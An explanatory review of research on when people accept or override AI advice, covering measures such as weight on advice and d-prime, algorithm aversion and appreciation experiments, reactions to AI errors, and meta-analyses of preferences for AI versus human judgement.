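# How beliefs about AI competence shape whether people override its outputs

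## What counts as overriding an AI, and when is it right?

Many AI systems advise people and leave the decision to them. For example, a shopper may think a used car listed online is overpriced for its high mileage, but see that an AI system has rated the price as reasonable. The shopper adheres to the AI's output if they go by that rating, and overrides it if they reject or change it and act on another answer.

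Doctors face the same choice when an AI recommends a treatment, and so does anyone who asks a chatbot a question. Psychologists and computer scientists have run many experiments on what influences this choice. Much depends on how accurate people think the machine is at the task (its perceived competence) and how accurate they think they are themselves. Either belief can be mistaken. Someone who overrides often may be rejecting good answers and keeping bad ones, so the experiments have to measure the quality of overrides as well as their number.

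### The advice experiment

Much of the evidence comes from a design psychologists call the judge-advisor system. A participant answers a question alone, sees advice, then gives a final answer. In *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019), 202 people guessed the weight of a 164-pound person from a photograph. They all then saw the same advice, 163 pounds, labeled as coming from either an algorithm or other people, and guessed again.

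With numerical answers, researchers can measure how far the advice moved someone. The usual measure is weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose someone first guesses 140 pounds, sees advice of 163 and settles on 150. The guess has moved 10 of the 23 pounds between the first guess and the advice, so the weight on advice is 10/23, or 0.43. A person who ignores the advice scores 0 and one who adopts it fully scores 1. Logg and colleagues also assign 0 to people who move away from the advice and 1 to people who overshoot it. The measure is undefined if the first guess equals the advice, because the denominator is then zero.

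Weight on advice measures only how much the advice influenced someone's estimate. In the example, moving to 150 cut the error from 24 pounds to 14, and adopting the advice would have cut it to 1. Had the person in the photograph really weighed 140 pounds, the same weight of 0.43 would have made the estimate worse. The best weight depends on the adviser. Logg and colleagues note that for advice from one randomly chosen person, splitting the difference (a weight of 0.5) is generally best, but people typically move only 30 to 35% of the way.

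An override can be partial, even in some decisions that look like a choice from a menu. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) lays out treatments on a grid of fluid volume and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). Participants could pick a plan the AI had mentioned, a plan one square away from it, or something else entirely. Choosing an adjacent plan helped preserve the quality of decisions when the advice was poor.

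### Four outcomes

Outcomes are simpler to classify in a yes-or-no task, where the AI is right or wrong and the person accepts or overrides its answer. Accepting a right answer is correct adherence, and accepting a wrong one is over-reliance. Overriding a wrong answer is corrective. Overriding a right answer is detrimental, and researchers also call it under-reliance.

Calling an override "corrective" is slightly generous when there are many possible answers, because a person can replace one mistake with another. In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) imagine two people who sort images into 1,000 classes with an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Both people accept every correct output and reject every wrong one. But because one is 80% accurate alone and the other 50%, they finish at 82% and 55% accuracy.

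Experiments reveal more about reliance when they record a person's judgement before showing the AI's advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sorts the trials in which exactly one party starts out right by whether that was the person or the AI, and by whether the person then kept their answer or switched to the AI's. When the two agree from the start, the final answer can't show reliance, because a person who ignored the advice would have given the same one. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines reliance as the probability that a person follows the AI's recommendation, given that it differs from their own. Experiments that show the advice straight away cannot measure this, so in them "override" can only mean a final answer that differs from the AI's.

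### When to go against the machine

Fok and Weld argue persuasively that an override should be judged by whether the person followed a good strategy, which is to rely on whichever of the two, person or AI, is more likely to be right. The more obvious test is whether the AI turned out to be wrong, but their examples show why they think it is a bad one. In the first, two loan applications are identical on paper and the AI predicts that both borrowers will repay, but one defaults. Judged by outcome, accepting the prediction was right once and wrong once, though no one could have told the cases apart. In the second, a person is right 60% of the time and an AI is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure, they should accept the AI's answer, and this remains good policy on the rare occasions when the AI is wrong.

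A person is right to override an AI when, given that they disagree, the person's answer is more likely to be correct than the AI's in that case.

The final condition is easy to overlook. Disagreement is evidence that someone has made a mistake, and it may be the person rather than the AI. Suppose that on questions of a certain kind a person is right 80% of the time and the AI 90%, and that their mistakes are independent. If they disagree on a yes-or-no question, one is right and the other wrong. The probability that only the person is right is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and the probability that only the AI is right is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. The person had good reason to be 80% sure before seeing the AI's answer, but is right in only 0.08 out of 0.26, or 31%, of such disagreements.

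How far confidence should fall depends on the AI's accuracy. For the same person:

| AI's accuracy on such questions | Chance that the person is right, once they disagree |
|---|---|
| 60% | 73% |
| 75% | 57% |
| 90% | 31% |
| 99% | 4% |

The balance tips at 80%, where person and machine are equally accurate, whether or not their errors are independent. Leaving out the questions both get right doesn't change which of them is right more often. The percentages in the table do change if the two tend to make the same mistakes.

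A person who knows only the two overall track records should therefore always defer or never defer, so the person and the AI together can do no better than the better of the two. To do better, the person has to know something about the particular case. Fok and Weld cite automatic camera exposure, which is usually accurate but can err in snowy landscapes. Experienced photographers recognise the scene and override the setting. Knowing which way a system tends to err can also help. If an AI almost never raises a false alarm, the person can accept its positive answers but should double-check its negative ones.

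The rule as stated also treats all mistakes as equally serious. When a missed tumour is worse than an unnecessary scan, the comparison has to be between expected payoffs, as Guo and colleagues set it up. The rule also depends on people's estimates of the machine's accuracy and their own. Fok and Weld concede that someone who judges these badly can follow the rule faithfully and still make the result worse.

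### Used-car prices: an experiment in numbers

The shopper at the start is modelled on the participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 240 people in Germany and Austria who had some experience of buying or evaluating used cars, and showed each of them 16 real listings. For each listing, participants saw photographs, technical details, the asking price and advice from OpenAI's language model GPT-5.1, then judged the price "reasonable" or "overpriced". Three independent automotive experts had determined the correct answers. The researchers picked the listings so that the AI was right on exactly 12 of each person's 16, so its 75% accuracy doesn't measure the model's skill with cars. Participants did not give a judgement before seeing the advice, so an override here is a final verdict that differs from the AI's.

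Averaged over the whole experiment, 100 decisions divided like this:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person accepted | 54.2 | 15.3 |
| Person overrode | 20.8 | 9.7 |
| Total | 75 | 25 |

People overrode the AI in 30.5% of trials, and about two-thirds of those overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one. They made the right decision in 63.9% of trials (54.2% by accepting correct advice and 9.7% by overriding wrong advice). If they had always followed the AI's advice, they would have been right in 75%.

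The participants had some sense of which verdicts were wrong. They rejected 9.7 of the 25 wrong verdicts (39%) and 20.8 of the 75 right ones (28%). The gap between those rates, about 11 percentage points, is their discrimination, meaning how much more often they override wrong output than right output. It was far too small for an AI this accurate. When an AI is right three times as often as it is wrong, overriding beats accepting every verdict only if people reject wrong verdicts at more than three times the rate they reject right ones. These participants rejected wrong verdicts at only 1.4 times the rate. With a 90% accurate AI, they would have needed more than nine times. The same behaviour would have beaten accepting every verdict only if the AI had been right less than about 58% of the time.

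A difference in percentage points is an imperfect measure of discrimination because it partly depends on how ready people are to override at all. Psychologists who study the detection of faint signals deal with this by using a measure called d-prime. Here, an override of wrong output is a hit and an override of right output is a false alarm. D-prime is the hit rate minus the false-alarm rate, after each has been converted into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. The hit rate of 39% sits at −0.28 and the false-alarm rate of 28% at −0.59, which gives a d-prime of about 0.3. Zero would mean no ability to tell right from wrong output, and 1 would mean, for example, overriding 69% of wrong answers and 31% of right ones. Mishra and colleagues do not calculate a d-prime, and one worked out from pooled rates blurs differences between people and between listings,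 so this figure is best read only as "low".

The study tested whether a richer display would help. One group saw only the AI's overall verdict. Other groups also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical details, a written explanation, or both. The share of right decisions rose from 61.8% with the plainest display to 66.9% with the fullest, because people overrode the AI less often and it was usually right. They overrode it in about 26% of trials instead of 35%, and caught 35.4% of its wrong verdicts instead of 43.8%. D-prime, which measures how well people distinguished right verdicts from wrong ones, stayed between 0.3 and 0.4.

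### Why the override rate proves nothing by itself

Fewer overrides went with better decisions in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, but fewer is not better in general, because accuracy also depends on which answers people override. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that is right on two thirds of yes-or-no questions and people who follow it two thirds of the time. At that same override rate, final accuracy is 100% if every override replaces a wrong answer and 33.3% if every override replaces a right one.

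By the same arithmetic, the used-car participants, who overrode 30.5% of the time, could have got anywhere from 44.5% to 94.5% of their decisions right. They got 63.9% right, compared with the roughly 60% expected from overriding at random at the same rate.

If these participants became more suspicious without getting any better at spotting errors, d-prime would stay at 0.3. If they then overrode half of the right verdicts, they would override about 62% of the wrong ones. They would catch far more of the AI's mistakes, so a training course with this effect would produce a large drop in over-reliance, even though overall accuracy would fall to about 53%.

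Guo and colleagues separate the two more formally. They first calculate the best score anyone could get by choosing, case by case, between the person's own answer and the AI's. Then they calculate the best score for someone who accepts the AI's answer exactly as often as the real participants did, but in the best possible cases. The gap between those two scores is the loss from relying on the AI too much or too little. The gap between the second score and the participants' actual score is the loss from poor discrimination.

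Guo and colleagues applied this to an earlier experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, with an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suspected over-reliance. Guo and colleagues found that participants did accept the AI's answer more often than was ideal, but that this lowered their scores very little. Almost all of the gap between their scores and the best attainable score came from accepting the AI's answer on the wrong questions. That gap may be overstated, because the main analysis estimates the best attainable score from the experiment's own data, which tends to set it too high. A more conservative estimate led to the same conclusion.

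Being able to tell when the AI is right or wrong does not always improve decisions much, though. Guo and colleagues also re-examined a study by Lai and Tan on spotting fake hotel reviews, where the AI was far better than the participants. Always accepting the AI's label would have beaten the participants' results in nearly every condition, and even a perfectly rational decision-maker would have gained little by also considering the human opinion. Such an experiment can show whether people defer enough, but almost nothing about whether they can override well.

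Discrimination was weak in the sepsis experiment too. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* reports no significant difference between good and poor advice in whether people's choices matched the AI's. The test could have missed a small difference, so this is weaker evidence than a measured discrimination of zero. Some participants saw a list of options to avoid, and when that list wrongly included a high-quality treatment, the share who chose the treatments on it fell from 15.5% to 4.1%.

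### Belief, trust and behaviour

The discussion so far concerns what people do, whereas many researchers have asked people what they think. A belief about accuracy ("this system is right nine times in ten"), a statement of trust on a questionnaire and an actual override are separate things, and each can change without the others. A person may think highly of a system and still override it on a question they know well, or distrust it and accept its answer because checking would take all afternoon.

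Stated trust only loosely predicts whether people follow an AI's advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants who scored higher on a trust questionnaire followed the AI's advice more often (a correlation of 0.425), but trust scores accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how much people followed it. Participants who made more use of the underlying evidence tended to report less trust. One explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed." A low trust score can therefore accompany either careful checking or blanket rejection, which have very different results. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) recommends that evaluations measure performance and recovery from errors as well as confidence and trust.

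Researchers have been slow to separate relying on an AI from relying on it appropriately. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies, selected from 729 search results, that scored people's reliance against whether the AI was right. They found that researchers often mix up the two concepts and use "appropriate trust" and "appropriate reliance" interchangeably. Eight of the studies report how often people agreed with the AI, and eight report how often they switched to its answer, but neither figure depends on whether the AI was right. Twenty also collected self-reports such as confidence or trust, which Raees and Papangelis argue do not necessarily show whether people rely on the AI at the right times.

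"Over-reliance" has no settled meaning. If a person starts out wrong, the AI is also wrong, and the person stays wrong, ten of the studies follow an approach that counts this as over-reliance. Another ten follow one that excludes the trial because there was no disagreement. The remaining two use a third scheme, which classes it as "detrimental reliance". Identical behaviour in two experiments could therefore lead to different published rates of over-reliance.

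The second approach comes closest to measuring discrimination. It measures how often people who start out wrong switch to the AI's correct answer, and how often people who start out right keep their answer when the AI is wrong. An intervention that merely makes people more trusting will raise the first rate and lower the second. Both rates require an initial judgement, which 20 of the 22 studies collected in at least some of their experiments. But these are the more careful studies, since Raees and Papangelis had already excluded others that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching. The wider literature is presumably more muddled.

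## Do people trust a machine's advice more or less than a person's?

Researchers who study automation suspect that people often overestimate how good a machine is before they see any of its work. They use the term "perfect automation schema" for the belief that a machine, unlike a person, should hardly ever be wrong. If people do hold this belief, their trust in a machine should start high and fall sharply at its first mistake, because they didn't expect one.

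Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, studied why people rely on automated aids too little in some situations and too much in others. In three studies at Cameron University, students with little experience of an aid considered it trustworthy and reliable. After seeing an aid make errors, they distrusted even reliable ones, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. That explanation made people rely on the aid more, even when doing so was unwarranted. A 2002 paper by Dzindolet and other co-authors also found that people preferred human judgement after seeing an automated aid err.

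Losing more trust in a machine than in a person after the same mistake can be reasonable, depending on what you believed beforehand. Suppose you think there is an 80% chance that a machine is right 99% of the time and a 20% chance that it is right only 70% of the time, so you expect it to be right about 93% of the time. You also think there is an 80% chance that a colleague is right 80% of the time and a 20% chance that the colleague is right 70% of the time, which averages 78%. Then each makes one mistake. A machine that is right 99% of the time rarely errs, so the mistake is strong evidence that you have the less accurate machine. By Bayes' rule, the probability that you have the better one falls from 80% to about 12%, and the accuracy you should expect falls from 93% to 73%. The accuracy you should expect from the colleague falls only from 78% to 77%, so you should now prefer the colleague.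 If the machine is in fact more accurate than the colleague, your mistake was expecting too much of it at the start.

Researchers disagree about how common such expectations are. Rieger, Kugler and colleagues note in *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema* that earlier research supported the schema but more recent research has contradicted it.

### Watching an algorithm make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports the best-known test of how errors affect trust. Its title has become the usual name for relying less on an algorithm than on a person who is no better. In Study 1, 361 people in a university laboratory played a business-school admissions officer. They read details of real past applicants, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted the class percentile each had gone on to achieve. A statistical model also predicted each applicant's percentile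 from the same details.

The researchers divided participants at random into four groups:

- The control group saw no forecasts.
- The "human" group made 15 forecasts and learned the right answer after each.
- The "model" group saw 15 of the model's forecasts with the right answers.
- The "model-and-human" group made 15 forecasts and saw the model's alongside the right answers.

Everyone then saw ten more applicants, with a $1 bonus for each forecast within five percentiles of the correct percentile. They first had to choose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine the bonus. The choice covered all ten applicants, so it was more like choosing a forecaster than overriding a single output.

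People who had seen the model perform were much less likely to choose it. They would have earned more with it, an average of $1.78 from the model's forecasts compared with $1.38 from their own. On a 1-to-5 scale, confidence in the model was 2.49 among people who had watched only the model and 3.04 in the control group. Participants also estimated how often each forecaster would land within five percentiles of the actual outcome, and the true rates can be inferred from the average bonuses.

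| What participants had seen | Confidence in the model | Confidence in themselves | Estimated success rate, model | Estimated success rate, themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3.04 | 2.70 | 47% | 37% |
| Their own forecasts | 3.17 | 2.47 | 48% | 27% |
| The model's forecasts | 2.49 | 2.60 | 28% | 33% |
| Both | 2.63 | 2.66 | 37% | 32% |
| True rate | | | 18% | 14% |

Watching the model made people's opinion of it more accurate. The control group thought it would succeed 47% of the time and those who watched it thought 28%, while it actually succeeded about 18% of the time. But people also overrated themselves. Those who saw only the model's mistakes lowered their estimate of the model and kept their inflated estimate of themselves, so they ended up believing that they were the better forecaster. A more accurate belief about a machine's competence can therefore lead to a worse decision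 if people still overrate their own.

This doesn't explain the people who saw both. They still rated the model's success rate slightly higher, and were about equally confident in the two. But across the studies, most people who were equally confident in both forecasters chose the human. It seems they had to think the model was clearly better before they would let their bonus depend on it. Participants answered these questions after making their choice, though, so some may have adjusted their stated confidence to justify it.

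Dietvorst and colleagues ran five studies using versions of this experiment. Of the 741 people who saw both the model and the human forecaster perform, 610 saw the model make smaller errors on average. Even these 610 chose the model less often than people who had never seen it perform, although the difference was not statistically significant in one of the four comparisons. In two of the studies, participants ranked American states by their number of departing airline passengers, and their errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. In another, people chose between the model and a different participant, and seeing the model perform still made them less likely to choose it, so pride in their own forecasts can't be the whole explanation.

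The effect can be modest. One analysis in the larger airline study covered people who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast. Most of them bet on the model whether or not they had seen it perform (55% of those who had, 63% of those who had not).

The same study suggests that people don't expect a model to be perfect. The control group expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it managed only 6. They expected to get about 17 right themselves and would have managed about 2. Both estimates were far too high, but they still allowed for about 20 errors by the model, and people held its errors against it even though they expected some.

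One possible reason is that people regard a machine's errors as permanent. Participants rated human forecasters as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. That difference could justify more patience with a person in the long run, but not during the ten paid forecasts, when nobody received any feedback to learn from.

### The same advice under two labels

The experiments by Logg and colleagues seem to show the reverse. People gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm, an effect the researchers call algorithm appreciation. When participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph (Experiment 1A), the average weight on advice was 0.45 under the label "algorithm" and 0.30 under the label "other people". Someone whose first guess was 140 pounds would therefore give a final answer of about 150 in the first case and 147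 in the second. The advice was off by only a pound, so people who thought it came from an algorithm did better.

Three further comparisons gave similar results:

| Experiment | What people judged | Weight on advice, "algorithm" | Weight on advice, human source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | A person's weight | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| 1B | Songs' places in next week's chart | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| 1C | Whether one stranger would like another | 0.38 | 0.26 |
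| 2 | A person's weight | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Experiment 1C is the most surprising of these because predicting romantic attraction is so unlike arithmetic. Logg and colleagues asked 119 academics, recruited largely through the mailing list of a society for research on judgement, to predict its result. On average, they expected participants to give human advice 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's, but participants gave it about 0.11 less. By then, researchers apparently assumed that people dislike algorithms.

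Experiment 2 tested whether the preference held in a direct comparison. Some participants had to choose between advice from an algorithm and advice from another participant, and 75% chose the algorithm.

In Experiment 3, which used the airline task from Dietvorst and colleagues, participants chose, before seeing any forecasts, whose estimate would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own. Confidence in the algorithm was about the same in both groups, but fewer people chose it over themselves because they were more confident in themselves (2.86 out of 5) than in a fellow participant (2.53). In a fourth experiment, national security professionals gave little weight to advice from either algorithms or people.

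People can prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's and still rely on it too little. In a follow-up with 671 people, Logg and colleagues told participants where the advice came from. The human advice was one randomly chosen person's guess, and the algorithm's advice drew on the guesses of 314 people. Participants gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.34 and the person's 0.24. The best weights would have been close to 1 for the algorithm, since an average of 314 guesses is far more reliable than one's own, and 0.5 for the person. Participants therefore underweighted the algorithm's advice by more than the person's.

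These labels also gave participants little information beyond the fact that "an algorithm" had produced a number. When asked what the word meant, 42% of people mentioned mathematics, equations or calculation, the most common kind of answer. A chatbot's paragraph of advice may not bring the same thing to mind.

### Why the two findings are compatible

The main experiments in the two papers tested different things, although the titles sound like opposite answers to one question. Dietvorst and colleagues measured how trust changes after people see an algorithm's errors, while Logg and colleagues measured trust before people had any evidence of the algorithm's performance. Trust can start high and then fall, as Dzindolet and colleagues had suggested.

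The control groups in *Algorithm Aversion* are the best evidence for this reading, because they had not seen the model perform either. Logg and colleagues point out that these groups mostly chose the model over the human forecaster, though they were about evenly split in the airline study whose materials Logg's team reused. Logg and colleagues also complain, fairly, that later papers cite *Algorithm Aversion* as proof that people distrust algorithms in general. *Algorithm Aversion* claimed only that seeing an algorithm err puts people off it.

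Most of the 2015 studies compared the algorithm with the participant's own judgement, while most of the 2019 experiments compared it with another adviser. Experiment 3 shows that this difference affects how often people choose the algorithm. But it can't explain why people chose the algorithm less often after seeing it make errors, because they also did so when the alternative was a stranger's forecast.

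A third difference is which behaviour the studies measure. Weight on advice measures how far people move their own estimate towards the advice, so it allows a compromise that an all-or-nothing choice does not. Someone may happily move 45% of the way towards an algorithm's estimate and still refuse to let it determine their pay for ten forecasts in a row.

Neither paper shows much about whether people override the right outputs, because in both, relying more on the machine meant being more accurate. In the 2015 studies, the model's forecasts were always more accurate on average, and people had to accept or reject all of them. In Experiment 1A, every participant saw advice that was almost exactly correct.

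### Which mistakes cost the most trust

*People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes* (Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, 2026) reports four experiments in which people relied less on an algorithm after seeing it make blatant mistakes, defined as mistakes that even people with little expertise confidently recognise. Blatant mistakes reduced reliance more than mistakes that were equally wrong but harder to spot, both for a statistical model in an estimation task and for a large language model in a reasoning task. In both tasks, people avoided another person after a blatant mistake much as they avoided the algorithm.

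That last result weakens the claim that people hold machines to a special standard. People may have trusted the algorithms in earlier experiments less partly because the algorithms' errors looked stupid. Müller-Trede and colleagues tested this by directly replicating an influential study of algorithm aversion, and found signs that blatant mistakes contributed to the aversion there too.

Judging an adviser by its obvious mistakes makes sense if those mistakes are a sign of general incompetence. In people they often are, since an accountant who can't add is unlikely to understand tax law. Obvious mistakes are a worse guide to the competence of AI systems, which can fail at things people find easy and succeed at things people find hard. People who judge an AI this way may reject a good system that occasionally makes an obvious mistake. They may also keep trusting a system that makes subtle mistakes,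 which are the ones they most need to catch.

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested how an AI tool's failures on easy tasks affect people's reliance on it. They showed 577 American adults the tool's ten attempts to draw diagrams from written descriptions. The tool failed on one, three or five of them, either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid money for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents for each diagram it drew correctly. A higher bid gave them a better chance of getting to use it.

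People bid less the more often they saw the tool fail, averaging 27 cents after one failure, 24 after three and 21 after five. But it made little difference whether they saw it fail on easy diagrams (23 cents) or hard ones (25 cents), and the gap was small enough to be chance.

The bids also changed less than the tool's record did. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had just seen would value an attempt at 45 cents after one failure in ten, 35 cents after three and 25 cents after five. Those values span 20 cents, but the actual bids spanned only 6. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted their own part in the work, which could explain why the bids were low but explains less well why they changed so little. In this experiment people reacted too weakly to the error rate, whereas algorithm aversion is usually described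 as reacting too strongly.

The null result for easy diagrams need not conflict with the work on blatant mistakes, because an error on an easy task is different from an easily recognised error. Participants in the diagram experiment learned whether each attempt had succeeded, so failures on simple and complex diagrams were similarly easy to notice, as Anthis and colleagues also think. Together, the two papers suggest that people respond to errors they can recognise, and pay less attention to what those errors imply about the system.

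People may also judge a method more harshly if it is unusual. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, gave 1,199 people short fictional case studies. In one, a college tested either its human admissions officer or an admissions algorithm, and whichever it tested did not flag 16 of the 30 applicants who would later fail to graduate. The text described one of the two methods as the convention: it had been in place for ten years, 85% of the field used it, and the system depended on it.

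When humans were the convention, 55% of participants who read about the officer's errors still recommended human officers, while only 11% of those who read about identical errors by the algorithm still recommended algorithms. When algorithms were the convention, the figures were 18% for the human and 19% for the algorithm. In the second case study, about testing loudspeakers for faults, the preference reversed when algorithms were the convention. There, 31% still recommended the algorithm after reading about its errors, and 7% still recommended the human after reading about the same errors.

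This effect is large, but some of it may have little to do with how people judge errors. If a system depends on its current method, people have a practical reason to keep that method whatever its faults. Ratings of how serious and worrying the mistakes were changed much less. On a six-point scale, people in the admissions study rated the algorithm's errors 0.78 points worse than the human's when humans conventionally made the decisions, and still 0.31 points worse when algorithms did. The participants were also judging a story, with no money or grades of their own at stake.

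All these experiments test how people react to errors, but people also see successes. *Hot Hands or Cold Bots?* (Herold, Lambrecht and Wengström, 2025) tested how beliefs respond to a mix of the two, recruiting 900 people and analysing the answers of 810. Each participant saw 24 sequences of eight outcomes, each a success or a failure, and decided for each sequence whether to count on the ninth outcome being a success. One group believed that the sequences came from AI models predicting share prices, a second that they came from people making the same predictions, and a third that they came from dice rolls. All three groups saw the same sequences.

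The study compared each mostly successful record with its mirror image, in which successes and failures were swapped. For human forecasters, people were 61 percentage points more likely to count on a success after seeing the mostly successful record. The difference was 56 points for AI and 30 for dice. People therefore learned from an AI's record almost as much as from a person's. A simple comparison of the AI and human groups found no significant difference, but a regression on the individual decisions found that people reacted somewhat more strongly to the human records.

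The regression also found that after a record of mostly failures, people were slightly less likely to rely on the human forecaster than on the AI. This fits poorly with algorithm aversion, because people who were especially unforgiving of machines should have relied less on the AI. Streaks of success or failure also made no detectable difference between the two. But participants judged a new forecaster each time and had no forecasts of their own to defend, so they had less reason to favor the human or the AI than the people who were competing with a model for a bonus.

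### Letting people adjust the output

Organisations want people to keep using a good algorithm after it errs. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) tried giving people a little control. In their first study, 288 people predicted the percentile scores of 20 real high-school students on a mathematics test. The participants learned that a statistical model could make the same predictions, with an average error of 17.5 percentiles.

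When participants had to choose between using the model's forecasts unchanged and using only their own, 32% chose the model. The share was 76% among participants who could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, and 73% among those who could replace 10 of the 20 forecasts with any number they liked.

People were more likely to choose a model when they could adjust its forecasts, but how much they could adjust them hardly mattered. In a later study with 816 people, 47% chose the model when they could not change its forecasts. This rose to 71% when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and was almost the same when the limit was 5 (71%) or 2 (68%). On average, people adjusted the forecasts by less than they were allowed, moving them by 5 percentiles when the limit was 10 and by 1.3 when it was 2.

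These adjustments are small overrides, and final forecasts in this study were more accurate when people could make them. The distribution of errors suggests that this was because people who could adjust the model were more willing to use it, and its forecasts were much better than theirs. The gain in accuracy therefore doesn't show that the overrides corrected the model's errors. An adjustment of 2 percentiles can do little to improve or worsen a forecast that is typically off by 17.5.

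In the airline task, 77% of people who could replace ten of the model's forecasts outright chose to use it, compared with 47% of those who couldn't change any, but the first group's final forecasts were no more accurate. Some people who chose the model changed its forecasts so much that they lost the benefit of using it. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that limiting the size of each change may work better than limiting the number of changes.

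Capping how far people can adjust a model's output makes sense for a forecasting model with no rare, disastrous errors. But when a system is occasionally badly wrong, people need to be able to make large corrections. If an AI system recommended a dangerous drug, for example, a cap would prevent the doctor from changing the recommendation enough.

The first three studies asked people to choose before they had used the model. In a fourth, 818 participants used it first. Some had to accept its forecasts unchanged while others could adjust them, and afterwards everyone learned how they had done. Those who could adjust the forecasts were more satisfied, more tolerant of errors and more willing to use the model again. A sense of control seems to protect trust both before and after mistakes.

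The low uptake in the groups without control also suggests that people can be put off a model without seeing it make a mistake. Dietvorst and colleagues told people in the airline task that the model was off by 4.3 ranks on average, and 47% chose it over their own judgement. Logg and colleagues used the same task but told people only that the model was sophisticated, and 66% chose it. The comparison is loose because the studies differed in other ways, including how many forecasts the choice covered. Still, telling people a machine's average error may be enough to make it look fallible, particularly if they don't know their own average error.

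### Is the reluctance shrinking?

*From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) combined 287 results from 136 studies that compared responses to AI with responses to a human doing the same job. The studies covered more than 119,000 people. On average, people responded slightly less favourably to AI, by 0.15 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.22). This means a randomly chosen response to AI would be more favourable than a randomly chosen response to a human about 46% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

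The results behind this small average varied widely. The middle half ran from 0.43 standard deviations against AI to 0.26 in its favour, and very little of this spread was sampling error. Part of it reflects the kind of decision involved, which is the focus of a separate meta-analysis by Qin and colleagues, and part reflects what the AI does. Acceptance was lower when the AI acted by itself than when it only gave advice, and higher when people saw the AI as more capable than a human. Acceptance was not detectably higher in studies where the AI was reliable, which is surprising given the experiments on visible errors.

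Li and colleagues found that acceptance has risen by about 0.02 standard deviations per year of publication, after allowing for other differences between studies. At that pace a gap of 0.15 would close in seven or eight years, but the projection is unreliable because the trend compares different studies and does not follow the same people. The technology being judged has also changed, from a statistical formula in 2015 to possibly a chatbot in 2024, so people could have become more accepting simply because they noticed the improvement.

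Familiarity could contribute too. Tariq and colleagues argue that people are harsh on whichever method is unconventional. If so, the penalty for an AI's errors should shrink as using AI becomes normal. Their results show that this had not happened everywhere by 2025, since participants judged algorithms very harshly for errors in a job described as a human one.

Some recent experiments find no initial reluctance to trust AI. In *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, Antoniou (2025) asked people to judge whether answers to economic questions were correct, and told them that either human economists or AI chatbots had written the answers. Participants did not systematically favour the answers attributed to humans, though the experiment could have missed a small bias. This result is not in itself a sign that attitudes have changed, because first impressions of algorithms were already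 favourable in the experiments that Logg and colleagues published in 2019.

Herold and colleagues provide a better test of whether seeing an AI's record still makes people less likely to choose it. At the end of their experiment, participants chose whether the final record would come from an AI or a person. About 82% of those who had spent the session looking at dice rolls, and so had no experience of either forecaster, chose the AI, compared with about 57% of those who had seen AI predictions. Those predictions had been successful exactly half the time, so participants had good reason to be unimpressed.

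People who had watched human forecasters with the same mediocre record chose a human about 18% of the time, the same as those who had watched dice. As in the studies from 2015, seeing a machine's imperfect results made people less willing to choose it, while seeing a person's did not. The comparison is slightly biased against the machine, though, because so few people wanted the human forecaster to begin with that a poor record could hardly have reduced the number much further.

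## In which kinds of decision do people defer to AI?

The same person may accept an algorithm's sales forecast but ignore its advice on whom to date. In *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, Qin and colleagues (2025) tried to explain such differences by combining 442 results from 163 studies (82,078 participants) that compared people's preferences for AI and for humans. They proposed that people prefer AI only when they think it is more capable than a human at the task and see no need for the decision to be tailored to them as individuals.

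People favoured AI by 0.27 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37) when both conditions held, and favoured humans by 0.50 (0.37 to 0.63) when at least one did not. A randomly chosen response to AI would therefore be more favourable than a randomly chosen response to a human about 58% of the time in the first case and 36% in the second.

People favor AI for tasks they think it can do well and for which they don't want personal treatment, according to MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others*. Forecasting a product's sales meets both conditions. Diagnosing skin cancer and recommending films do not, because people want personal treatment even if the AI is as good as a human. Running an experiment on volunteers needs little personal treatment, but people doubt that AI can do it well.

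Qin and colleagues also averaged the results for each combination of the two conditions, here without eight outliers. Positive numbers mean that people favoured AI:

| | No need for personal treatment | Need for personal treatment |
|---|---|---|
| AI more capable than people | +0.27 | −0.43 |
| AI not more capable | −0.47 | −0.36 |

The average drops by about 0.7 standard deviations whether one or both conditions fail. Individual studies vary a lot. Even where both conditions hold, the researchers' 80% prediction interval for a new study runs from 0.14 against AI to 0.67 in its favour.

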